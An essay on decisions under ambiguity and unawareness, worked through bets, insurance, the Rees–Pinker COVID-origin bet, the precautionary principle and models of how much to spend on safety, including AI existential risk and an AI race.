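Every deal Ann and Bob have considered depends on a description of the harm. Suppose Bob now accepts Ann's figure of 0.1% for a fire. He still worries that, because the process is new, it may do some damage neither of them has thought of. He can't ask a supplier for a device to protect against that damage, and he can't tell Ann what would count as it happening.

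### Unknown odds and unknown outcomes

In *Investing in the Unknown and Unknowable*, Zeckhauser (2010) separates three conditions an investor may face. Under risk, he knows the probability of every possible future. Under uncertainty, he can list the futures but doesn't know their probabilities. Under ignorance, he can't even complete the list. Economists often call uncertainty "ambiguity" when a person has a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, and they say he is unaware of whatever is missing from his list. Bob faces ambiguity if all he can say about a fire is that its probability lies between 1% and 5%. The damage he can't describe is an unknown unknown.

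The line between risk and ambiguity is not sharp. *Risk and uncertainty*, an online essay that draws on the philosopher Dominic Roser, points out that even a die may be worn or loaded, so nobody knows its odds for certain. At the other extreme, anyone can say whether a virus that has just appeared is more likely to kill fewer than a million people or more than a trillion. Roser compares a policymaker who discards a shaky probability to a pilot with poor eyesight who closes her eyes. On this view, Bob's range shows how weak his evidence is, but he still has good reason to use it.

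Unawareness is hard to treat as a weak form of knowledge. *Unawareness, Beliefs and Speculative Trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2009) contrasts it with the belief that an event has probability zero. Someone who gives a gas leak zero probability is certain that it won't happen, and should sell a ticket that pays out on a leak for almost nothing, but someone who has never thought of gas leaks has no such certainty. The chemists who introduced CFC refrigerants around 1930 valued them for being neither poisonous nor flammable. Nobody raised the possibility of damage to the ozone layer until the 1970s, so the chemists had not judged how likely it was.

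People can still know that their lists of risks are incomplete. Bob may put a 1% chance on "something I haven't thought of", and Ann may put 0.01% on it. These numbers have some meaning, since Bob and Ann can both look at how often new processes have surprised people before, but neither of them can describe the event they are putting a number on.

### When a range of probabilities stops a bet

Ambiguity can prevent a bet even when both sides can describe the event perfectly. Suppose Ann and Bob want to bet on a fire in another town, in a building where neither owns anything. Bob thinks its probability is between 1% and 5%, and Ann thinks it is between 0.05% and 2%. A ticket pays $100 if the fire happens. If Bob wants to be sure he isn't overpaying, he will pay at most $1, the ticket's value at the bottom of his range. Ann will ask at least $2, its value at the top of hers, so they can't trade.

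If Ann and Bob had each used the middle of their range, about 1% for Ann and 3% for Bob, both would have accepted any price between roughly $1.03 and $3. When they use their full ranges, they can bet only if Bob's lowest figure is above Ann's highest.

Two well-known theories lead to this result. In the 1980s, Truman Bewley proposed that someone with a range of probabilities should keep what he has unless a change looks better at every probability in the range. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang showed in 1992 that an investor who judges each position by its least favourable probability will neither buy nor sell within an interval of prices. For Bob, that interval runs from $1 to $5.

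The theories give different results once Ann and Bob have something to lose. Suppose they own the building and each has $1,000,000 of property inside. Under the worst-case rule, Bob now evaluates his position using a 5% chance of fire, because a fire would hurt him with or without a ticket. He will pay up to $5 for a ticket and Ann will still sell at $2, so they trade. Ann will also buy the $10,000 safeguard without Bob's help, since at the top of her range it saves her $20,000. Under Bewley's rule, doing nothing has a special status, and the range of probabilities makes both of them reluctant to act. Bob will pay less than $10,000 for the safeguard and Ann will want more than $9,500 to install it, so their bargaining range shrinks from $21,000 to $500.

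Ambiguity may therefore prevent a bet between bystanders while encouraging insurance and precautions among people who are exposed. The effect depends on whether people respond to a vague estimate by guarding against the worst or by leaving things as they are, and neither habit is easy to defend in every case. *Risk and uncertainty* quotes Roser's objection to the worst-case rule, which is that extinction is a possible result of any climate policy, so the rule can't rank the policies. Restricting the rule to "realistic" outcomes requires judging probabilities, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Avoiding unknown odds can look just as strange. Most people would rather draw from an urn in which half the tickets win than from one with an unknown share of winners, but few would still choose the first urn if only 1% of its tickets won.

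Generous terms can also make up for vague odds. According to Zeckhauser, the economist David Ricardo bought British government bonds four days before the Battle of Waterloo with no basis for calculating the chance that Napoleon would lose. He knew that few others were bidding and that the seller was eager, and he is said to have made a million pounds. Zeckhauser adds that such purchases are attractive only when the person on the other side is unlikely to be better informed. If Ann suspects that Bob knows more than she does, a gap between her buying and selling prices protects her, however precise her estimate is.

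### What a deal loses without a description

Unawareness is a bigger problem, because Ann and Bob can't specify which event would trigger a payment. Ann could promise to pay "if something unforeseen goes wrong", but after any loss she could say that she had foreseen it, and Bob could say that the part that mattered was new. They also can't set a price, because Bob's 1% covers everything from a ruined carpet to the loss of the building, so the expected loss could be $10 or $10,000. Nor can Bob spend the money on a specific safeguard, because he doesn't know whether he needs a sprinkler against fire, a filter against fumes, or something else.

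Waiting will help even less than it would with a fire. If Bob puts the yearly chance of unforeseen damage at 1% and Ann puts it at 0.01%, it would take 232 years without such damage for the evidence to favour Ann by ten to one. Even that figure assumes the damage is equally likely to appear every year. CFCs had been in use for more than forty years before anyone understood what they did to the ozone layer, and each of those years without trouble would have counted in an optimist's favour. Zeckhauser points out that when AIDS had killed only 31 people in the United States, nobody would have predicted tens of millions of deaths worldwide.

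People who are unaware of different things may still make deals, but for bad reasons. Suppose Ann offers to sell Bob the process for $100,000, its value to anyone who knew only the published facts. Ann has thought of a lawsuit that lowers the value to $90,000, and Bob has thought of a new use that raises it to $110,000, but neither has thought of what the other has. Each is delighted with the deal and assumes that the other, knowing only the published facts, finds the price merely fair.

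The no-trade theorem for people who share a prior doesn't rule out this sale, because neither Ann nor Bob can draw conclusions from a possibility they haven't conceived of. Heifetz and colleagues prove that a common prior is not enough to prevent speculative trade when awareness differs. They also prove that the parties can't all be certain, and certain of each other's certainty and so on, that everyone strictly prefers to trade. If Bob reveals how much he wants the process at that price, Ann should conclude that she has missed something, though she won't learn from his eagerness what it is.

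A written agreement does not remove the difficulty, since two people may read the same words differently. Suppose Ann promises to compensate Bob if the process "releases anything harmful", and it produces a vibration that ruins his instruments. Both signed in good faith, but Bob thinks a vibration is a release, while Ann had pictured fumes and liquids. The economists Simon Grant, Jeff Kline and John Quiggin have modelled such contracts, in which the parties disagree about whether a condition has been met because they are aware of different possibilities. If people expect such disputes, they may prefer a cruder contract that shares less of the risk but leaves less to argue about. For example, Ann might simply pay Bob $500 a year for the nuisance of having her next door.

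### "Any loss, whatever the cause"

The obvious fix is for Ann and Bob to bet on whether the building suffers any loss above $100,000 this year, whatever the cause. Bob would then be covered against dangers neither of them can name.

He would also be covered against burst pipes. Suppose both think ordinary causes have a 2% chance of producing a loss of that size. Adding their figures for unforeseen damage brings Ann to 2.01% and Bob to 3%, so they can trade a $100 ticket at any price between $2.01 and $3. But on Bob's own figures, two payouts in three would have nothing to do with Ann's process. A loss would be only about 1.5 times as likely on his view as on hers, so whoever won would learn very little. They may also be unable to agree on a price. If both are unsure about pipes and put the chance of a loss from ordinary causes anywhere between 1% and 3%, a cautious Bob will pay at most $2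 and a cautious Ann will ask for at least $3.01.

Property insurers sell something similar. An all-risk policy covers accidental physical loss from any cause it doesn't exclude, while a named-perils policy covers only the causes on a list. After a loss under an all-risk policy, American courts generally expect the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies. The insurer can set the premium without imagining every danger, because its records of overall losses already include past surprises.

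All-risk policies typically exclude wear and tear, war and nuclear accidents. Insurers added exclusions for terrorism after the September 2001 attacks and for infectious disease after COVID-19, and they are now adding them for AI. An all-risk policy therefore protects best against a new kind of disaster the first time it happens. The policy also has to define the outcome it covers, even though it leaves the cause open. Many businesses that closed during the pandemic claimed for lost income, but most American courts held that a closure without physical damage was not a physical loss.

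When an insurance policy excludes some causes of loss, someone has to establish what caused the loss. In 2017, malware known as NotPetya disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under all-risk policies. Western governments blamed the Russian military. The insurers did not dispute that Merck had suffered a huge loss, but they invoked an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023, nearly six years after the attack, that the exclusion did not apply, and the remaining insurers settled the following January.

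### Bioterror, bioerror and COVID-19

The astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker had the same trouble with a $400 bet. Rees bet that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event" within six months starting no later than 31 December 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with effects like those of an attack. Pinker accepted in 2017, with the winnings to go to charity. Their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), gives their reasons. Rees thought that rare, extreme events dominate the total risk, so a long period of improvement can mislead. Pinker answered that an extreme and specific kind of event is unlikely if it has never happened, and that few people want senseless destruction and fewer still could engineer a superbug.

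A pandemic then easily passed the threshold. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, counts 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020. Pinker had won if the virus came from an animal, and Rees had won if it escaped from a laboratory. In January 2021 Pinker could have claimed his winnings, because most experts favoured an animal source, but the two agreed at once to wait for better evidence. By that June they thought their bet might never be settled.

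An outcome-based trigger would have avoided this problem. Rees would have won a bet on a million casualties from any outbreak in 2020, without anyone needing to know what had happened in Wuhan. But Rees and Pinker wrote that Pinker would never have accepted such a bet, because both of them regarded natural pandemics as a constant threat. The clause about the cause made their bet impossible to settle, but it covered the only point on which they disagreed.

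Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, explains that neither he nor Rees had foreseen events so "causally ambiguous", and that they eventually adopted a criterion and deadline from the forecasting website Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of eleven said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Ridley went through the list shortly before the deadline. It included the Chinese agency, which he thought would never say this, and Public Health England, which no longer existed. Most of the others had expressed no view.

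Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved as "No", so Pinker won under the agreed rule. The site's forecasters had put the chance of a "Yes" at 1%. But Pinker had told Ridley that he would put the probability of a laboratory origin at 0.6, so by his own estimate he probably deserved to lose. He wrote in his letter that his winning doesn't resolve the scientific question.

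The origin of Covid is still an open question. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, finds that the odds strongly favour a research-related origin. The estimate uses six observations, including the city of the first outbreak, the lack of known earlier hosts and two features of the viral sequence, and Weissman calls it crude. Superforecasters, people who are good at forecasting, lean towards a natural origin. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet that new evidence over two years would not move polls of superforecasters towards the laboratory theory. In *Open Thread 446* he reports that they favoured a natural origin at about the same rate as before, and that he won $250,000.

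Alexander's bet could be settled on time because its trigger was an opinion. He kept the terms secret until then to avoid influencing the result. Another bet on the same subject, described in his *Practically-A-Book Review*, had a $100,000 stake on each side and went to two judges, who received $5,000 each for about a hundred hours of work. This arrangement was close to the paid judge that paulfchristiano had imagined. Official findings are less reliable triggers than they sound. In *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021), Metaculus asked whether a federal body would find that the virus came from a laboratory in Hubei, and the question resolved as "Ambiguous".

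But judges and forecasters can rule only on events that have already happened and that people can describe. None of these triggers would have helped someone who, in 2017, feared a kind of disaster that nobody had imagined.

### Precautions that need no named danger

Some precautions, such as a wall, can protect against dangers no one has identified. Bob can therefore pay for them even when he can't say what they are for, and no one has to decide afterwards whether the right sort of accident occurred. He and Ann can agree on the wall today, compare its price with what it might save, and share the cost as they would for a sprinkler.

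Suppose Ann could make her floor twice as strong as it needs to be for $3,000. If a collapse would cost the two of them $2,000,000, the extra steel pays for itself once the chance that it prevents a collapse is above 0.15%. Engineers build in margins like this because loads, materials and calculations all turn out differently from what they expected. But the steel can prevent a collapse only if the unforeseen problem is too much weight. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had allowed for the steady push of the wind, but in 1940 a moderate gale set the deck twisting until it broke. Making the bridge stronger against that steady push would not have reliably prevented the failure.

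Zeckhauser remarks that in an unknowable world, if none of your bridges ever falls down, you are building them too strong. This is a useful warning about cost for someone who has many bridges and can manage without one, but a town with a single bridge has good reason to build it stronger.

Containment limits how far damage spreads. Suppose Ann could move the process to a concrete outbuilding that rents for $8,000 a year. Bob, who gives unforeseen damage a 1% chance, would pay up to $10,000 for walls that stopped everything. Walls that stopped only seven harms in ten would be worth $7,000 to him, less than the rent. That fraction is hard to estimate because he has to guess how a danger no one has identified would spread. Rees and Pinker mention a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that began with a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey. The laboratory was built to contain viruses,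 but investigators suspected that this one had escaped through the drains.

Monitoring is cheaper, but it helps only if there are warning signs. Zeckhauser contrasts unknowable events that strike suddenly with those that build up gradually, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. If half of all unforeseen damage would build up slowly enough for Ann to stop it, sensors and someone to read them are worth $5,000 a year to Bob. He also has to choose what to measure, since temperature sensors won't detect a vibration. A warning has no value if Ann is free to ignore it, so he should make her agree in advance to shut down if any reading moves outside its usual limits, even if neither of them knows why it moved.

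Bob could also keep a cash reserve instead of paying for Ann's process. If he holds $200,000 and earns three percentage points less on it than he would elsewhere, the reserve costs him $6,000 a year. He can use it for a flood, a lawsuit or an illness, and unlike with a bond, nobody has to prove specified damage first. But it only helps with losses that money can repair, and only if someone is selling what he needs, which nobody was for a Covid vaccine in March 2020.

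Going slowly tends to cost the most. Suppose the process would earn Ann $200,000 a year, and Bob asks her to run it at a tenth of full size for the first year. She loses $180,000 in profit. If the damage would shrink in proportion, the trial reduces a $2,000,000 loss to $200,000, so it is worth its price only if the chance of damage in that first year is above 10%. Bob puts the chance at only 1%. A three-month trial costs $45,000 and breaks even at 2.5%, provided that any fault would appear within three months. A trial makes more sense when early profits are small, or when a mistake at full size would be permanent.

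Some dangers appear only at full scale, so a small trial would be falsely reassuring. Some steps also look small but can't be undone. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that somebody could construct smallpox as well. Rees and Pinker note that some scientists would have allowed the experiment but not its publication. Once the method was published, destroying the team's samples would not have made other people forget it.

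### Does ignorance favour caution?

All these calculations used Bob's 1%, and Ann may ask why she should care about a danger that he can't describe. One answer is the precautionary principle, which Simon Grant and John Quiggin defend as a rule of thumb for people with limited awareness. Such people know from experience that they overlook possibilities, though they can't say which ones they are overlooking now. They therefore have reason to avoid actions that expose them to unfavourable surprises, and to prefer ones whose consequences they understand.

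Ann can reply that surprises may be pleasant. Zeckhauser quotes the investor Warren Buffett's remark that virtually all surprises are unpleasant, but suspects this is partly a matter of perception. A terrorist attack makes headlines in a day, while a decline in terrorism takes years to notice. When thousands of people grow rich from unexpected changes in property prices, newspapers report them only as statistics. If he is right, our memory of past surprises makes the unknown look worse than it is. Ann's argument still fails when her own gains are limited to $200,000 a year and Bob could lose everything.

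A precaution can also cause unforeseen harm. In *It's a no brainer. Just play safe*, Friedman gives the example of margarine, which nutritionists for decades advised people to eat instead of butter to protect their hearts. Much of it consisted of trans fats, which a later review of studies linked to a 34% increase in deaths from all causes. His other example is the American biofuels programme, which turns about a third of the country's maize into alcohol to reduce carbon emissions. He argues that it does not reduce them, and that it raises the price of the main food of some 200 million poor people.

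In both examples, people used a substitute on a huge scale, which made it a new process. A thicker floor or a cash reserve is less likely to have such effects. The concrete outbuilding, though, might trap a gas that would have drifted harmlessly out of Ann's windows. If Bob wants to rely on Grant and Quiggin's argument, he should apply it to his own proposals and choose precautions that people have used for a long time.

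Philosophers have found it hard to state the precautionary principle. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson reduce it to a template, in which enough evidence of severe enough damage requires a remedy, and ask how much evidence is enough. Suppose there is some evidence that an experimental reactor will melt down. If the required amount of evidence never varies, it is the same for a meltdown that would kill ten people as for one that would kill ten billion, which is absurd. If the required amount falls as the damage gets worse, somebody has to decide how bad the damage is, and developers and environmentalists will disagree. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen objects that any rule for public decisions involves weighing competing interests, and that ordinary politics exists to do this. Carter and Peterson reply that here the problem affects the content of the rule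 as well as how people apply it.

Expected loss handles both meltdowns without difficulty, but it needs a probability, and people turn to the precautionary principle when they don't trust theirs.

The other puzzle concerns dangers so improbable that everyone should ignore them. The principle would forbid almost everything if it didn't exclude such dangers. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but isn't sure that the analysis is right. Carter and Peterson point out that multiplying that chance by the probability that the analysis is right makes the danger look even smaller, so doubt about the analysis becomes a reason to worry less. Doing the same with the probability that the substance is safe would make the danger look larger, but they see no principled reason to prefer that calculation.

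Multiplying leaves out what happens if the analysis is wrong. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure of the method, and the chance of harm is one in a billion if the method is right but one in a thousand if it is wrong. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about one in ten thousand, and almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Doubt doesn't always raise the estimate, however. In Steglich-Petersen's example, a man in Baltimore suspects that he has read the weather forecast for Chicago. His doubt gives him no reason to expect more thunderstorms, because Chicago's weather may be better or worse. Whether doubt raises or lowers an estimate depends on what a person would believe without the analysis, so Bob has to say what he would believe about Ann's process without it, and why.

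### Cowen's argument and Alexander's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that ignorance should make people less worried about AI. In a 2023 post, which Alexander quotes at length, he argued that nobody foresaw the consequences of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He thinks people who try will become too pessimistic, because it is easier to destroy than to create. They can briefly describe how everything might blow up, but no one can describe in advance the long process by which millions of people adapt to a new technology. Cowen therefore regards human extinction through AI as one distant possibility among many, and would press ahead with the technology.

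In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander describes the fallacy as arguing that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He asks the reader to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People wouldn't know what was going to happen, and they wouldn't find that reassuring.

Alexander tries several ways of making Cowen's argument work and finds a problem with each. Base rates don't settle the question because each side can choose the comparison that suits it. One side can point out that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, and the other that early human species repeatedly gave rise to more intelligent successors that replaced them. Counting possible outcomes doesn't work either. If extinction is one of a hundred, it has a 1% chance, but a person could lower this to half a percent just by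 inventing another hundred stories about friendly aliens. And a danger nobody has proved can still have a probability above zero.

These replies show that "we are safe" does not follow from "we don't know", but they do not show that the danger is large. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, and he accepts that such a number needs its own support. He also suggests that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but that can't be a general rule. If Bob knew nothing about the starship and gave 50% each to trade, conquest and missionary work as its main purpose, his probabilities would add up to 150%, and anyone could make a Dutch book against him. Roser's objection to treating unknown outcomes as equally likely also applies, because there is often no natural way to divide them up.

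Cowen's observation about stories still holds despite the reply. Suppose there are ten ways for a technology to end badly and ten for it to end well, all equally likely. If people can imagine nine of the bad ones but only three of the good ones, they will hear three times as many frightening stories as hopeful ones and may think the chance of disaster is 75%, when it is 50%. Knowing about this bias is a reason to move back towards 50%, but not to go down to 1%. Pinker had made a related point about doomsday predictions, saying that people see pessimists as serious and responsible and optimists as complacent. Both observations are reasons to distrust the number of alarming stories as a measure of risk, and to examine how each disaster is supposed to happen.

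### Making both sides commit to a figure

If Bob may cite dangers that he can't name, nothing in the argument so far stops him from asking for a wall, then a thicker wall, then a ban. We can at least require him to use the same probability of unforeseen damage for every new process, though that doesn't settle how much he and Ann should spend in total. Suppose he puts it at 5% a year. If thirty tenants have each run a new process for ten years without such damage, the chance of that record would be about two in ten million if he were right. At 1% a year, the chance would be about 5%, which is evidence against that figure but doesn't rule it out. If he thinks Ann's process is more dangerous than the other thirty, he has to point to something about it that makes it so, and his fear is then no longer entirely about the unknown.

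Bob must also count the dangers of going without risky research. Rees and Pinker cite an estimate that the world loses 1.65 billion years of potential life every year to premature death. A ban on risky biomedical research would prevent some unforeseen disasters but also some unforeseen cures. Having to pay for part of each precaution would also restrain Bob, though less if he is rich.

Ann can't dismiss every unnamed danger by asking for details. If she thinks the chance of unforeseen damage is 0.01% a year, she expects to lose only $100 a year by promising to cover Bob's $1,000,000 against anything the process does, with no exclusions. She may refuse for lack of money. But if she offers to cover fire and fumes but won't cover "anything else", she shows that she doesn't believe her own figure. Insurers ignored such dangers when they wrote broad liability policies in the United States for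 decades without charging for the diseases that asbestos would cause. The claims helped bring Lloyd's of London close to ruin in the early 1990s.

An insurer's records could test both estimates. Suppose the insurer has covered similar buildings for a total of 2,000 years and has paid for ten serious losses whose causes appeared nowhere in the original risk assessments. That is 0.5% a year, half of Bob's figure and fifty times Ann's. They would argue about whether the buildings were similar enough, as Alexander's comparison of inventions with successor species suggests. But they could settle part of that argument by betting on how many of the insurer's next hundred serious losses will have a cause that the assessment missed. An arbiter would only have to compare each claim with a document written beforehand, and neither Ann nor Bob would need to guess what the causes will be. They could not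 use the bet to learn about a disaster larger than any the insurer has survived.

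## How large should a safety budget be when people disagree about the danger?

An insurer's records might bring Ann's and Bob's estimates closer together, but Ann and Bob would still have to decide how much to spend. The $10,000 safeguard was a simple case, because they could only buy it or do without it. Most safety money pays for inspections, tests and staff, and an organisation can choose how much of each to fund. Its safety budget is all the money, staff and computing power it uses to reduce a risk, plus any delay it accepts for that purpose.

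### Spending until the last dollar saves a dollar

Suppose Ann and Bob join the board of a company whose plant could do $1 billion of damage. Ann puts the chance of that damage at 1% and Bob puts it at 10%. Each extra dollar spent on safety reduces the risk by less than the one before, because engineers fix the cheapest faults first. The board should keep spending as long as another dollar lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar.

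To turn this into a figure, the board needs to know how quickly spending reduces the danger. A convenient assumption is that spending *s* cuts the probability from *p* to *p·exp(−s/k)*, so that every further sum *k* leaves about 37% of the remaining danger. If *k* is $2 million, halving the risk costs about $1.4 million, and halving it again costs the same. If *L* is the damage, the company's spending and its remaining expected loss add up to

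*s + pL·exp(−s/k)*

One more dollar saves *(pL/k)·exp(−s/k)* dollars of expected loss. That equals exactly one dollar when

*s = k·ln(pL/k)*

If *pL* is below *k*, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the best budget is zero.

Ann estimates that the first dollar spent on safety saves $5 and that the best budget is $3.2 million. Bob estimates that the first dollar saves $50 and that the best budget is $7.8 million. His estimate of the risk is ten times hers, but his budget is only 2.4 times as large. This is because he thinks the first $4.6 million would bring the risk down to 1%, which is where Ann thinks it already is. From there he would spend the same $3.2 million that she would. Both would stop when they thought the remaining risk was 0.2%.

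Wrongly adopting Ann's budget costs more than wrongly adopting Bob's. If Bob is right and the board adopts Ann's budget, the spending and remaining expected loss total $23.2 million, $13.4 million more than with Bob's budget. If Ann is right and the board adopts Bob's, the extra cost is only $2.8 million. A director who thinks they are equally likely to be right should use a probability of 5.5% and spend $6.6 million, which is more than the midpoint between their budgets.

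These figures assume that the board counts the whole $1 billion. A company worth $40 million that counted only what it could itself lose would spend nothing by Ann's estimate and $1.4 million by Bob's. The figures also leave out any reserve against dangers nobody has identified, since the board has no value for *p* or *k* in those cases.

### What the money buys

Now suppose safety work is less effective, and *k* is $10 million. Ann's budget falls to zero and Bob's rises to $23 million, although neither has changed their mind about the danger.

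| Cost of halving the risk | Value of *k* | Best budget at 1% | Best budget at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.14 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| $1.4 million | $2 million | $3.2 million | $7.8 million |
| $6.9 million | $10 million | 0 | $23 million |
| $35 million | $50 million | 0 | $35 million |
| $69 million | $100 million | 0 | 0 |

When safety is very cheap, a small sum buys nearly all of it. As it gets more expensive, a worried person will spend more, until the money would achieve too little to be worth spending. Two directors who both accept Bob's 10% estimate could therefore disagree about the budget, with one wanting $35 million and the other nothing, because they have different views of how much safety the money would buy. Someone who refuses to fund safety work may think the danger is small or that the work is useless, and if it's the latter, arguing about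 probabilities won't change their mind.

Getting *k* wrong can cost more than getting *p* wrong. If Bob's 10% is correct but the board believes *k* is $2 million when it is $10 million, the board will spend $7.8 million and leave the risk at 4.6%. The total cost is $20.5 million higher than necessary, compared with $13.4 million for using Ann's probability by mistake. The board can also learn about *k* sooner than about *p*, by paying for some repairs and counting the faults before and after. This helps only if the faults it can count are related to the accident it fears.

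Real safety work doesn't always follow such a smooth curve. Half a containment wall may be worth nothing, in which case Ann and Bob must again choose between buying the whole wall and buying none of it. Some dangers also can't be eliminated completely, no matter how much is spent.

### The price of a statistical life

Public bodies must put a dollar value on deaths before including them in *L*. They usually use the value of a statistical life, the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $1,370 a year less for a job with a 1 in 10,000 lower annual chance of death. Together they give up $13.7 million a year, and on average one fewer of them dies each year. The US Department of Transportation adopted that figure for 2024, up from $12.5 million for 2022. At this value, a crash barrier that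 saves one life on average is worth building for $5 million but not for $30 million.

British departments use a figure somewhat over £2 million, based largely on surveys asking people what they would pay for greater safety. The American figure is roughly four times as high. Much of the difference must come from the method, since Americans are not four times as rich as the British.

The wage method also depends on what workers believe about the risk, which may differ from the true risk. If the 10,000 workers thought the safer job lowered their chance of death by 2 in 10,000, they were valuing a life at only $6.85 million. An economist who uses the true risk will overestimate that value, and the error will affect every decision that relies on the figure.

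Other objections concern fairness and scale. Poor people accept danger for less money, so an agency that followed wages strictly would spend less on protecting them. American agencies generally avoid this by using one average for everybody. The figure also comes from choices about very small risks, so it may not apply to large ones. Someone who gives up $1,370 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death may not have the $1.37 million it would take to avoid a 1 in 10 chance at the same rate. Multiplying the figure by the number of deaths treats a large disaster as no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

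### When the cost is grossly disproportionate

British safety law favours the person at risk over the person who would pay. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal interpreted those words in a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and the employer must show this.

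Neither Parliament nor the courts have said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. Nuclear inspectors have used factors ranging from about 2 for small risks to the public up to 10 for larger ones. If the factor is *g*, the company must keep spending until the last dollar saves only *1/g* of a dollar, so its budget becomes *k·ln(gpL/k)*.

If *k* is $2 million, a factor of 10 raises Ann's budget from $3.2 million to $7.8 million, which is what Bob wanted without the factor. The law has the same effect on her spending as a tenfold increase in her estimate. But Bob could apply the factor to his own estimate and ask for $12.4 million, so they would still disagree by $4.6 million.

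Economists object that the test wastes lives as well as money. At a factor of 10, the last $10 million buys only $1 million worth of safety, and spending the same money on a more dangerous road might save ten times as many people. This objection is strong when one authority controls both budgets, but weaker against a private company, which would probably not spend the savings on somebody else's road. The company also usually produces the risk estimate, and the factor leaves some room in case that estimate is too low.

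Governments could apply either test to disasters that might kill millions. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Longtermists often rely instead on the value of all the people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments can't base policy on that argument, because it would justify reducing the risk of human extinction even if this required extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

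### Jones's calculation for AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than the country's annual output per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He uses the comparison to show that people accept large losses to avoid a risk of that size, without claiming that the country chose the right amount.

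In Jones's model, a society must choose how much to spend before a single moment of danger. In the central case, the danger comes after ten years and has a 1% chance of killing everyone if society does nothing. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. The removable risk shrinks along the same exponential curve as in the plant example, and spending one year's national output would cut it in half. Jones gives no weight to future generations.

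The best budget in this case is 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At the current size of the American economy, that is nearly $5 trillion a year. The formula *k·ln(pL/k)* would give about 21%. Jones's answer is lower because people mind each further sacrifice more as they become poorer.

| Change from the central case | Best spending, share of output per year | Extinction risk that remains |
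|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

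When people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of four, from 0.5% to 2%, the best budgets based on those estimates differ by a factor of 2.8. As in the plant example, the best budget is lower than in the central case both when safety work is less effective and when it is more effective.

Jones also finds that society's best safety budget is roughly zero when the product of three numbers is below one. The numbers are the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of output. In the central case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. With an initial risk of 0.1%, it would be 0.3, so somebody with that estimate could accept the rest of the model and still refuse to pay.

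To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The initial risk, for example, was equally likely to be anything from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% of output in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%.

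Somebody who is unsure which run is correct has to choose a single budget and live with it whatever the truth turns out to be, so the average of 8.1% isn't a recommendation for them. The best budget for the undecided director in the plant example also wasn't the average of Ann's and Bob's.

A more serious problem is that no one has measured how much AI safety spending reduces the risk. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* praises Jones's paper as bold but points to huge uncertainty about its underlying figures. Jones assumed a range for the spending's effectiveness from useless to nearly perfect, and that choice largely determines how often the best amount to spend comes out as zero. His lower figure is easier to defend. Jones says in Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school that he can't give the right number but that it is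 far above current spending. His modelling suggests at least 1% of American output, or more than $310 billion a year. An optimist who rejects even that figure has to argue that the danger is very small or that the money would achieve very little.

### Safety spending in a race

Jones's society acts like one person with one set of beliefs, but companies competing to build AI each set their own budgets. Computing power that a company uses for safety can't help it win. The safety tax is the extra cost of a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one.

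Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model such a race. Each player buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A player's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which harms all the players. A player that puts *X* units of computing into safety and reaches performance *P* achieves

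*S = A·X^α·P^(−θ)*

*S* is the odds against that player causing a disaster, so an *S* of 9 means a 90% chance of safety. *A* is the productivity of safety work, *α* determines how much safety improves with more computing, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Performance grows with computing to the power *β*.

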